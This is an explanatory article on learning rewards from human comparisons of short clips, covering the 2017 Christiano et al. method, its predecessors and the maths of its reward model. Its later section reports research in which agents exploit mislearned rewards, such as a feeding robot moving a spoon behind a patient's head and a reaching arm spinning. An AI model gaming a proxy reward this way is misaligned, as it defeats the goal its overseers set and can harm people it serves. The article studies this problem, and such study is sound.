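# Learning rewards from short clip comparisons in Atari and MuJoCo

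## Before 2017: comparing whole trajectories

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by asking people which of two examples of its behaviour they prefer. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a numerical score that a programmer defines in advance, while the preference-based kind infers a score, or a substitute for one, from people's choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), working at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, extended the idea to large tasks and deep neural networks. They trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by showing people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. Researchers had already spent several years testing the idea at a much smaller scale. Their tasks had a handful of variables, a program usually stood in for the human judge, and in the work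 closest to the 2017 method the judge had to rank each attempt as a whole.

### Basic terms

The *agent* is the program that learns. It interacts with an *environment* in discrete timesteps. In one standard environment, the agent controls a simulated cheetah and should make it run. The *Half Cheetah* page of the Farama Foundation, which now maintains this environment, describes the cheetah as a flat, two-dimensional robot with nine links and eight joints. At each timestep the agent receives an *observation*, here 17 numbers giving positions and velocities of the cheetah's body parts, and sends back an *action*, here six torques between −1 and 1. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights. A *trajectory* is the record of alternating observations and actions. One full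 run of the cheetah normally lasts 1,000 timesteps, or 50 simulated seconds. A *clip* is a short sequence of consecutive observations and actions from a trajectory.

After every action the environment also issues a *reward*, a single number. The cheetah's reward has two parts, which the Farama Foundation's *mo-halfcheetah* page lists separately: running forward, with weight 1.0, and the cost of using the motors, with weight 0.1. Written out,

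r = v − 0.1 × (sum of the squared torques),

where v is the forward speed at that timestep. Posture does not appear in the formula. A cheetah that slides along on its back earns exactly as much as one that gallops, provided that speed and torques are the same. Anyone who wanted a gallop would have to rewrite the reward, and it is not obvious how.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its value. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return. It needs only the reward values, not the formula that produces them, so the values can come from a *reward model*, a neural network trained on people's choices.

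An *on-policy* algorithm learns from trajectories that the current policy has just produced. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, then discards the data and collects more. An *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from experience produced by older versions of the policy or by other policies. It usually keeps this experience in a *replay buffer*, a store of past timesteps (observation, action, reward, next observation) from which it repeatedly draws random batches. Off-policy learning therefore learns more from each simulated step. But when the rewards come from a reward model, every update of the model leaves outdated rewards in the buffer.

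### The test beds

Learning from clip comparisons is meant for tasks without a reward, but nearly all the experiments use environments that already have one so that researchers can measure the results. They hide this *true reward* from the agent, train it on comparisons alone, and then check how much true reward it collects.

The Atari games test learning from images. The Arcade Learning Environment, a software package from 2013, lets a program play Atari 2600 games. The program sees the screen and chooses joystick moves, and the true reward comes from the game's score. For the robots, MuJoCo, a physics simulator from 2012, computes how jointed bodies move and collide. OpenAI Gym, a collection of environments with a common programming interface, supplied the simulated robots for the 2017 experiments, including the cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant".

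Two later task collections also run on MuJoCo physics. DeepMind released its Control Suite in 2018, with walkers, a cheetah and other bodies. Its tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 at each timestep, which makes returns easier to compare across tasks. Meta-World, from 2019, has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, and researchers usually report how often the arm succeeds.

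### Why people compare instead of scoring

A person could in principle replace the reward formula and score each timestep, but the agent needs too much experience for this to be practical. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million timesteps, at 15 timesteps per second of play, or more than 900 hours for one run on one game. At one second per timestep, a person would need nearly 14,000 hours to score them all, or about seven years of full-time work. In some earlier experiments with real human feedback, the agent learned only while the trainer was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues judged this infeasible for Atari and too expensive even for the simplest robots they studied. A person can realistically judge only a small sample, so a model fitted to those judgements has to score the rest.

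Scoring runs consistently requires a stable scale. Someone who watches an untrained cheetah lurch forward by a metre may give it seven out of ten, then give the same lurch a two after an hour of watching better runs. A model trained on both scores would have to fit contradictory data. Comparisons avoid this problem as long as the person still puts the two runs in the same order. Christiano and colleagues reported that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks and on tasks with no programmed reward. They based this on practical experience and reported no measurements of how far scores drift.

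The other obvious alternative is demonstration, as in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where an expert performs the task and an algorithm infers a reward that would explain the performance. But a person can't easily control a simulated cheetah's six joints by hand. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues ordered the options from most to least expertise required: assigning a reward to every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and ranking two attempts.

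Comparing two runs demands little of the expert but also provides little information. If the expert can only pick one run or the other, each comparison yields at most one bit, and it shows which run the expert prefers but not by how much. Either the expert has to answer a great many queries (a query is one pair shown to the expert), or the algorithm has to choose its queries well. The two closest forerunners of the 2017 work both relied on choosing queries well.

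### Distance to a hidden policy

In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, as the 2017 experiments later did. Their system placed the simulator in some state and ran two policies from there for a few timesteps. The expert then chose the clip that was closer to the desired behaviour. They considered pairs of short demonstrations "an intuitive and manageable object for experts to assess".

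The model behind the answers assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind. To measure how far a clip is from that target, one runs the target policy from the same starting state and adds up, timestep by timestep, the distance between the two states and the distance between the two actions. The target policy may act at random, so the measure d is the average of this sum over many such runs. The probability that the expert prefers the first clip is then

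P(first preferred) = Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how noisy the expert is. If both clips are equally far from the target, the probability is one half. With σ = 1, a first clip that is closer by one unit wins about 84% of the time.

The algorithm used the answers to sample policies that could plausibly be the target, and kept the most probable one. It went straight from answers to a policy without reinforcement learning, though Christiano and colleagues describe the distance to the target as its reward function. The algorithm also used the sampled policies to choose queries. One strategy looked for starting states from which two sampled policies would behave very differently. Another, about ten times slower, generated many candidate queries and picked the one whose answer would, on average, most change the algorithm's probability distribution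 over policies.

Wilson and colleagues tried this on four small control problems: swinging up a two-link robot, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart, and keeping a bicycle upright. On the car problem, 50 queries from the slower strategy did as well as more than 500 random ones. On the two-link robot, 25 random queries were enough, so choosing queries more carefully could help little.

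These results show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, which the experiments guaranteed. The "expert" was a program that knew a hand-designed target policy and answered using the same formula that the learner assumed. The policies had between 12 and 100 parameters and used hand-chosen features of the state. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state, plus some knowledge of which states are worth starting from. The bicycle experiments started from nearly balanced positions, because from most others the bicycle falls under any policy. Assuming a single target is also a problem, because two cheetahs may run equally fast with different gaits, and a measure of distance to one gait will penalize the other.

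### Ranking whole attempts

The second line of work came from a French group motivated by swarm robotics, where the goal is set for the whole swarm and nobody knows what reward to give a single robot. An expert can still watch and say whether the latest attempt was an improvement. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) tested a first version of this approach on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a method for choosing which attempt to show the expert next.

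In each round of APRIL, the agent performs one whole trajectory and the expert ranks it against the best one so far. The algorithm then updates its estimate of what the expert values and searches for a new policy to show. To make trajectories comparable, a clustering algorithm groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into a set of typical situations, and each trajectory is represented by the fraction of time spent in each situation. The value of a trajectory is a weighted sum of those fractions. A ranking version of the support vector machine sets the weights as small as possible while putting the preferred trajectory ahead by a fixed margin in every comparison, with a penalty for each violation.

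Suppose, as an invented example, that the cheetah is always lying down, standing or striding. The first trajectory spends 70%, 20% and 10% of its time in these situations, the second spends 10%, 30% and 60%, and the expert prefers the second. The differences are −0.6, +0.1 and +0.5. The smallest weights that put the second trajectory ahead by a margin of 1 are these differences divided by the sum of their squares (0.62), or about −0.97 for lying down, +0.16 for standing and +0.81 for striding. The expert's single answer about two whole trajectories thus gives a value for each situation, which amounts to a reward for each timestep. This reward is crude because the fractions leave out the order of events, so no weighted sum of them can express that striding is good only after standing up.

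Akrour and colleagues' algorithm, APRIL, chooses the next attempt using all the weightings that agree with the expert's rankings so far. A candidate trajectory splits these into weightings that place it above the current best and weightings that place it below. APRIL favours candidates for which the trajectory the expert then picks has a high expected value, so the query is meant to improve the result as well as the model. The exact calculation is intractable, so APRIL approximates it by solving two ranking problems, one for each possible answer.

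The tests were the car in the valley and a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy sets the drug dose over 12 months. After about 15 rankings, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with an expert's demonstration. In both tests, a program did the ranking without mistakes, preferring, for instance, the car that reached the top soonest.

In the 2014 paper, Akrour and colleagues now allowed for mistakes by the expert. They assumed that the expert always answers correctly when two trajectories differ in value by more than some threshold, and that below it, errors become more frequent as the values get closer. With this model, the pole on the cart took two interactions on average, the bicycle 15, and a grid of 25 squares about 30. A small humanoid robot, the Nao, learned to reach a target posture in 10 interactions when the problem had 13 states and in 24 when it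 had 20. In the grid experiment, the simulated expert made more errors when the algorithm assumed a less competent expert, whatever the expert's real competence. Assuming less competence slows learning, so the algorithm keeps showing poor attempts, which are hard to tell apart.

Christiano and colleagues described the 2012 and 2014 systems as assuming that the reward was linear in hand-coded features. That description fits the 2014 pole-balancing test, which used nine preset features, better than it fits APRIL, which derived its features by clustering. Both systems relied on a short list of features that captured what mattered, and no such list was available for an Atari screen.

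The length of the trajectories was the other obstacle. The 2014 bicycle runs lasted up to 30,000 timesteps. Wilson and colleagues had described 300 timesteps in the same simulator as a few seconds of riding, so a human judge would have had to watch a successful run for minutes to give one answer. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that the long demonstrations in APRIL made ranking errors more likely, but objected that Wilson's short clips depended on knowing the interesting starting states. In 2012 they had already noted that an expert may dislike a trajectory because of a fragment of it, and had proposed learning from fragments as future work.

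Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, argue that many short clips give more information than a few long ones of the same total length when each answer is binary. They also found, through analysis and a small experiment, that clips can be too short as well as too long.

The 2017 method kept the loop from Akrour's work, in which a learned reward guides the agent and the agent's new behaviour supplies the next queries. It replaced the linear formula with a neural network and used short clips that did not have to begin from the same state. Christiano and colleagues reported using about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments but less than 10 times as much human time, so each comparison took less than about a tenth as long. The human time for Akrour's experiments can only be a rough estimate, because a program answered the queries in most of them.

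## 2017: how clips were chosen, shown and judged

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people judged clips while the agent was still learning. The researchers had to decide how long the clips should be, which pairs to show people, when to ask for judgments, and what instructions to give. Each run had only a few hundred or a few thousand labels, so each decision affected what the reward model could learn.

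### Three processes at once

Three programs run at the same time. The first is the agent, which does ordinary reinforcement learning except that its rewards come from the reward model. The second picks pairs of clips from the agent's latest trajectories and sends them to a person to compare. The third retrains the reward model on the person's answers and sends the updated weights to the agent.

The programs run asynchronously, so the agent does not stop while a person compares clips. In an independent reproduction on GitHub, *learning from human preferences*, clips take almost no effort to produce, so the agent queues one for the labelling program only if the queue is empty and discards the rest. Between questions, the labelling program spends half a second collecting new clips. Labels are scarce, so the labelling program never discards one and waits until there is room to pass it on. A background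 thread receives the labels while the reward model trains, and the new weights reach the agent automatically.

On Atari, the reward model typically trained on one label for every ten timesteps of play. Over 50 million timesteps, it processed 5 million training examples, so it used each of the 5,500 labels about 900 times on average. Christiano and colleagues used only the latest 3,000 labels for training at any time, because a better agent reaches situations that earlier clips did not contain and they wanted the new labels to carry enough weight.

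Under this arrangement, the reward changes while the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because other researchers had already used them successfully on problems with changing rewards. Both of their algorithms are on-policy. For Atari they used *advantage actor-critic* (A2C), with 16 copies of the game running in parallel and an update after every five steps, so each update used 80 fresh timesteps with up-to-date rewards. For the robots they used *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), which collects a batch of trajectories and limits how far a single update can shift the policy. This limit should reduce the damage from a temporary error in the reward model.

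TRPO relies on small updates to keep the agent trying different actions, but if the reward changes, the agent may already have settled on behaviour that the new reward doesn't favour. The researchers therefore had to add an *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for acting unpredictably. It was 0.01 for every robot except the swimmer, where it was 0.001.

*LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several people with conflicting goals, points out that outdated rewards in the replay buffer can make learning unstable with an off-policy algorithm. But LEMUR learned far more slowly from the same number of timesteps when it used an on-policy algorithm instead of its usual off-policy one. The researchers in 2017 could accept slower learning because simulated timesteps were much easier to get than human answers.

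### The labeller's task

The labeller compares two clips shown side by side. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) show the screen for the game Qbert, which has four buttons under the clips: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. The labeller can answer faster with the arrow keys.

When a labeller judged two clips a tie, the researchers kept the comparison as a label split evenly between the clips, which pushed the reward model towards giving both the same summed reward. They discarded every comparison marked "can't tell". They told labellers in the pendulum task to expect many ties when both pendulums had fallen over, and many "can't tell" answers when a pendulum was off the screen. Atari labellers were told to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused.

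*DAPPER* (2025), a paper on teaching robots skills through comparisons, reports a test in which people judged about 60% of very similar clip pairs indistinguishable. When they did state a preference, it was correct more than 80% of the time, even for the most similar pairs. Without a tie button, they would presumably have guessed on many of the pairs they couldn't tell apart.

Most of the labellers in 2017 were contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm. One of the researchers labelled the cheetah and a robot arm called Reacher because time was short. The contractors took three to five seconds per query on average. At that speed, 700 queries for a robot take 35 to 58 minutes, and 5,500 for an Atari game take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. Christiano and colleagues reported that the longest experiments took five hours, near the faster end of that range. In the GitHub reproduction,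 the first 500 answers took about an hour, or about seven seconds each.

### What the researchers told the labellers

The general instruction was to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events visible in the clip. For Atari, the researchers also told labellers to ignore how the agent got into its situation, how many lives it had left and which level it had reached. Two clips almost never start from the same state, so without this rule a labeller might prefer a clip just because the agent started in a lucky position.

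Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before labelling clips from it. The researchers explained that short clips often don't show what a game is about, especially to someone who has never played it.

Each task also came with its own description of good and bad behaviour. The researchers defined the one-legged hopper's centre as the joint closest to its pointy end. The top priority was for this centre to move to the right, and moving left was worse than not moving. If the two robots were roughly tied, the one with the higher centre won. These criteria are close to a reward for forward speed plus a small bonus for height. For the four-legged ant, standing upright came first, then the height of the centre if neither robot was upright. Speed was only a tiebreaker when both ants were upright or neither was.

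Some of the instructions told labellers how to weigh good moments against bad ones. In Reacher, the goal is to keep the tip of an arm near a red dot. The researchers told labellers that alternating between near and far is worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. Suppose one arm spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2, while another stays at distance 1. If the reward at each timestep is minus the distance, both arms average −1 and the clips should tie. If it is minus the squared distance, the first arm averages −2 and the second −1. A labeller who follows the instruction therefore teaches the reward model to penalize large distances more than proportionally.

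For the Atari games, the researchers told labellers roughly how much weight to give different events. In BeamRider, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was "very bad". Labellers were to treat a clip that began after the agent had died as average play, but a clip that might contain even one frame of the death as definitely bad. This concentrates the penalty on the death itself and leaves the seconds after it neutral.

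The researchers supplied much of the goal in words, and the contractors applied it to the clips. The labels still saved the researchers work, since nobody had to define "shooting an enemy ship" in terms of pixels. Changing the goal was also easy. In one variant of the racing game Enduro, the instruction was to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, and neither the program nor the scoring rule had to change. But on the standard tasks, the experiments tested whether people could convey a goal the researchers could already describe, not whether labellers with only a vague idea of the task would agree on what good behaviour is.

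*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) includes a study in which people rated clips one at a time. Like the raters in 2017, they first read a guide to good and bad behaviour, modelled partly on the earlier protocol.

The instruction to judge only what is visible also fits the reward model, which scores a clip by summing its rewards and so excludes anything that happens after the last timestep. Labellers following the instruction should exclude it too, though they may not always manage to. The researchers also removed the torque penalty from the robots' true rewards, because viewers can't see torques and couldn't be expected to account for them.

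Christiano and colleagues had to make sure that the agent could learn the goal only from the labels. In the standard versions of several robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the agent can learn something about the task even if it never receives a reward. The researchers removed these early endings and instead added a penalty to the true reward, which the agent had to learn about from the labels. Atari games display the score, so the researchers covered it with a black rectangle in all seven games, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

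### Why one to two seconds

Robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 timesteps depending on the task. Atari clips lasted 25 timesteps, or 1.7 seconds at 15 timesteps per second.

Christiano and colleagues chose these lengths by looking at how long people took to answer. In early experiments, shortening clips below one to two seconds did not significantly reduce the time per clip, because labellers still needed a while to understand the situation. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun.

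Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip and significantly less helpful per frame. A longer clip shows more behaviour and context, but the labeller still gives only one answer, which doesn't reveal which moments decided it. If a single frame and a 1.5-second clip both take three seconds to judge, the clip is the better use of that time. Beyond that length, each extra frame takes more of the labeller's time and helps less.

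The researchers also tested clips of a single timestep on the robots, using 700 labels per run and averaging five runs for each task. The agents performed very differently from those trained on full clips, and the researchers concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons of single frames to get the same results. They did not run this test on Atari, where the reward model needs four consecutive frames as input.

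A program answered the queries in this test using the true reward, so the poor results with single frames must come from how little information each label provides, not from human confusion. A comparison between two 30-timestep clips constrains the rewards of 60 timesteps together, while a comparison between two frames constrains only two. People would also have difficulty judging motion from a still picture.

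*LEMUR* includes a similar test on a simulated cheetah, with 300 queries per simulated teacher and clips of 1, 35 or 50 timesteps. Agents trained on shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 timesteps, while the agent trained on 50-timestep clips overtook the others and kept improving. The test favours long clips because it fixes the number of queries instead of the viewing time, and a 50-timestep clip contains 50 times as much behaviour as a single timestep.

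Assmus and colleagues fixed the viewing time instead. If a person watches N timesteps in total, clips of length L yield N/(2L) pairs. Their bound on the error in estimating how good a policy is has two terms:

(1/(1 − γ)) × √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν.

Here γ is the discount factor, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and ν is the largest error a person makes when guessing how well the agent will do after the clip ends. Longer clips increase the first term, because fewer pairs fit into the viewing time, but reduce the second, because the future being guessed at is discounted more heavily. In tests on the cheetah with simulated answers and clip lengths from 5 to 40 timesteps, the best length grew with N.

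The bound suggests that no single clip length is right for every label budget, though it doesn't apply directly to the 2017 method, which uses a reward model and asks people not to guess about the future. The best length also depends on the task. The 2026 rating study found clips of 50 timesteps too short for people to assess the behaviour properly. It allowed clips of up to 200 timesteps, but avoided much longer ones because they make reward learning harder.

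### Which pairs to show

The agent produces far more clips than anyone can watch, so Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by *disagreement sampling*, which favors pairs on which several reward models disagree. They trained three models, each on its own random resample of the labels, so that the three would differ most where the labels left the outcome uncertain. Choosing pairs at random would waste some queries on comparisons whose outcome the reward model can already predict.

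To choose which comparisons to request, the program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs from the agent's latest behaviour. Each of the three reward models then predicts which clip in each pair a person would prefer. The program sends the labeller the pairs with the highest variance across the three predictions.

Take two invented pairs, with the predictions written as the probability that a person prefers the left clip:

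| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.107 |
| Pair B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but the program would show the labeller pair A because the three models disagree about it. Whichever clip the labeller prefers, at least one model will have to change. For pair B, all three predictions are close to 50%, perhaps because the clips look alike. A person might well answer "tie", and the reward models would learn little. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) says the agent asks about the pairs where it is most uncertain, which here means the pairs where the models disagree most.

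The ranking also depends on which quantity the variance is calculated from. A later open-source library, imitation, lets users choose the quantity, and by default uses the logit, the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the three predictions for a third pair are 0.999, 0.99 and 0.90. All three models clearly favour the left clip, and the variance of the probabilities is only 0.002. But the odds are about 1,000, 99 and 9 to 1, and the variance of their logarithms is 3.7, against 3.2 for pair A. Using logits, the program would therefore choose this pair over pair A, even though the models agree on which clip is better.

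Christiano and colleagues called their rule for choosing pairs a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour and colleagues tried to do in APRIL, but left that for future work. In some tasks the rule made the results worse. The GitHub reproduction chose pairs at random. In *LEMUR*, choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large gave a consistent but modest gain over random choice, smaller than the gain from longer clips.

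### When to ask

The agent cannot learn anything useful until the reward model has labels, but labels on an untrained agent's clips are little help in judging the situations a better agent will reach. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked for many comparisons at the start and then gradually fewer.

On the robots, they collected 25% of the labels from an untrained policy that acted at random. For a budget of 700, that means 175 labels. After T timesteps of training, the labelling rate was proportional to

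2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000).

The rate falls to half its initial value after 2 million timesteps and to a quarter after 6 million. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* announced an open-source version of the system, RL-Teacher. An example in the instructions for *rl-teacher* uses the same number of initial labels, 175. A person first answers that many queries about random behaviour. The reward model then trains on the answers until it stops improving, and the agent starts to learn after that.

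For Atari, the researchers collected 500 labels from the untrained policy and went through them 200 times to train the reward model before the agent started learning. They wanted to reduce the risk that an untrained reward model would push the agent into bad behaviour from which it could not recover. The rate then fell in steps every 5 million timesteps, roughly in proportion to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000).

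If the rate followed this curve smoothly, the first tenth of a 50-million-timestep run would receive about 29% of the remaining 5,000 labels. By the end, the rate would be one eleventh of its initial value. The schedule was only approximate with human labellers, because the contractors worked at an uneven pace. The GitHub reproduction used a constant label rate and still trained an agent to keep level with the other cars in Enduro.

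### How much of the behaviour people saw

Christiano and colleagues reported that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. The Atari figures confirm this. With 5,500 queries, two clips per query and 25 timesteps per clip, people judged at most

5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 timesteps

out of 50 million, or 0.55%. The true share may be slightly lower because the same timestep can appear in more than one query.

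In the abstract on the conference website, Christiano and colleagues give a lower figure for the share of the agent's interactions that received human feedback, about 0.1%. Leike and colleagues repeat that number. It would fit an Atari run of the same length with about 1,000 queries, but not one with 5,500.

In shorter runs, people can judge more than 1% of the agent's experience. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers during about 70 hours of experience. Each answer compared two 1.5-second clips, so the labeller watched 45 minutes of behaviour, or 1.1% of the total. The Enduro agent that learned to stay level with other cars needed about 1,300 queries and 4 million frames. If those frames are timesteps, people judged about 1.6% of them. The percentage depends heavily on how long the agent trains, so the number of queries is a better measure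 of human effort.

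## 2017: from a choice between clips to a reward for each timestep

A label records only which of two clips a person preferred, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a numerical reward at every timestep. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people's choices depend on the sum of the rewards over each clip's timesteps. Nobody observes those rewards, so the reward model estimates one for each timestep, and training adjusts the estimates until their sums predict the choices.

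### From two sums to a probability

Let S₁ and S₂ be the summed rewards that the reward model gives to the two clips. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to turn paired comparisons into scores. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(S₁) gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂))),

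which is the logistic function of the difference between the sums. Equal sums give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.731, and a difference of 3 gives 0.953. Wilson and colleagues' formula from 2012 had the same structure, but it compared distances to a hidden policy and used the normal curve instead of the logistic one.

Christiano and colleagues compared their rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of summed reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

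The sum has no discounting, so a reward counts the same wherever in the clip it occurs. Christiano and colleagues noted that it would also have been reasonable to use a discount, or to infer the labeller's own discount from the data.

Suppose the reward model gives rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the three timesteps of one short clip, and 0.1, −0.1 and 0.0 to those of another. The sums are 1 and 0, so the model predicts a probability of 0.731 that a person will prefer the first clip.

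Training compares this prediction with the label using the *cross-entropy loss*,

L = −μ₁ log P − μ₂ log(1 − P),

where the logarithm is natural and μ₁ and μ₂ are the shares of the label that go to each clip. If the person preferred the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the person preferred the second, the loss is 1.313. A tie gives each clip half a label and costs 0.813 here. The lowest possible loss for a tie is log 2, or 0.693, which the model reaches when the two sums are equal.

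Ties therefore set a minimum for the average loss, and this minimum varies between games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up from the same two companies, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) measured it with a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries from the game's own score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none, which makes ties common and the minimum loss high.

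In Enduro, the loss stayed at more than four times the floor, yet the agent learned to play well. The car earns points continuously at a rate that depends on its speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and the simulated teacher still prefers one of them. The reward model got many of these close comparisons wrong but learned to recognize crashes, which matter far more. A high loss can come from pairs that hardly affect how the agent should play.

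### How one answer reaches every timestep

When the person prefers the first clip, the loss is log(1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂))). Its derivatives are

∂L/∂S₁ = −(1 − P) and ∂L/∂S₂ = 1 − P.

S₁ is a plain sum, so raising any one of its rewards raises S₁ by the same amount. The derivative of the loss with respect to each reward in the preferred clip is therefore −(1 − P), whatever happened at that timestep. In the example, 1 − P is 0.269, so training pushes all three rewards in the first clip up and all three in the second clip down, each with a strength of 0.269.

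If the rewards were independent numbers, a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 would change the first clip's rewards from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to about 0.227, 0.527 and 0.327. The middle timestep would still have the highest reward, but only because it started with the highest. The label doesn't indicate which moment decided the person's choice.

For any label, the push on each of the first clip's rewards is μ₁ − P. In the example, a tie would push each of them down with a strength of 0.231 and each of the second clip's rewards up with the same strength. The push weakens as the prediction gets closer to the label. Once the difference between the sums reaches 3, another label in favour of the first clip pushes with a strength of only 0.047.

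The reward model can still learn to tell timesteps apart because the rewards are not independent. One network computes all of them with the same weights, so a label that changes the reward of one timestep also changes the reward of every similar timestep in other clips. If the person prefers the first clip, a training step changes each weight w in proportion to

(1 − P) × (sum of ∂r/∂w over clip 1 − sum of ∂r/∂w over clip 2).

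Anything that occurs equally often in both clips adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out. Over many labels, training raises and lowers a feature's reward about equally if the feature appears as often in losing clips as in winning ones. If it appears mostly in winning clips, its reward keeps rising.

An invented shooting game shows how this works. At each timestep the agent hits an enemy, moves left or does nothing, and the reward model has one number for each event: h for a hit, m for a move to the left and n for doing nothing. All three start at zero. A person answers two queries:

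| First clip | Second clip | Label | What the label requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| hit, left, nothing | nothing, nothing, nothing | first clip | h + m > 2n |
| left, nothing, nothing | nothing, nothing, nothing | tie | m = n |

The first label alone raises h and m by 0.5 each, so moving left gets as much credit as hitting an enemy. The second label then pulls m and n together until they are equal, so the reward model can fit the first label only by giving a hit more reward than doing nothing. Together, the two labels identify the hit as the valuable event, although the person never pointed to a timestep.

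Real clips rarely separate events this cleanly. An agent usually has to aim before it hits anything, so aiming appears more often in winning clips and gets some of the credit. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward is positive for all behaviour that high reward typically follows, which may make learning easier for the agent. Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the game's score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 timesteps. With a simulated teacher, the two generally agreed well, especially over the longer stretches. This fits with the labels, which give much more information about whole clips than about the exact timing of rewards within them.

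### Events that always occur together

Suppose the agent in the invented game moves left whenever it hits an enemy and at no other time. The second query then can't arise, because no clip contains a move to the left without a hit. Every prediction depends only on h + m − 2n. If n is 0, a reward of 2 for the hit and 0 for the move predicts the same answers as 1 and 1, 0 and 2, or 5 and −3, so more labels on the same kind of clips can't help distinguish between these rewards.

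The solution reached depends on the training method. If h and m start at zero, each label changes them by the same amount, so both end up at 1. A penalty on large weights also favours the equal split, because 1² + 1² = 2, while 2² + 0² = 4. The agent can then earn reward by moving left without hitting anything.

Once the agent starts doing so, disagreement sampling may expose the mistake. If the three reward models have learned different splits, say 2 and 0, 1 and 1, and 0 and 2, they give probabilities of 50%, 73% and 88% that a person prefers a clip with one move to the left over one in which nothing happens. The program is then likely to show this pair to a person. If all three models have learned 1 and 1, they give the same probability, and disagreement sampling does not prioritize the pair.

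*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error "reward confusion" and relates it to a known problem with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents trained on the game's own reward can learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much damage such errors can do. They trained reward models for Reacher and two tasks in which a robot assists a patient. They used 52,326 comparisons of simulated trajectories, nearly ten times the number of labels in a 2017 Atari run, and a program labeled each comparison according to the true reward. The researchers then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

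| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward was higher for the failing agents than for the successful ones, so the problem was the reward, not the reinforcement learning algorithm. In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so the distance to the mouth shrank along with the *signed* difference in position, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The reward model relied on the signed difference, so the robot earned even more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

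In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The reward model's inputs included the arm's joint angles and speeds, which are not part of the true reward. Removing such irrelevant inputs greatly improved the results. The model's high accuracy on new pairs did not reveal the failures, because those pairs came from the same kind of trajectories as the training pairs.

Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before the agent started learning. In the 2017 method, people keep judging new clips during training, so a labeller would probably soon see a clip with a spoon behind someone's head and prefer the other one. Tien and colleagues also pointed to interactive queries as a way to separate the causes of reward from features that accompany them.

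### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether rewards are too high or too low overall, even with perfect labels on every possible pair. Adding a constant c to the reward at every timestep raises both clips' total rewards by c times the number of timesteps in a clip, so the difference between the totals stays the same.

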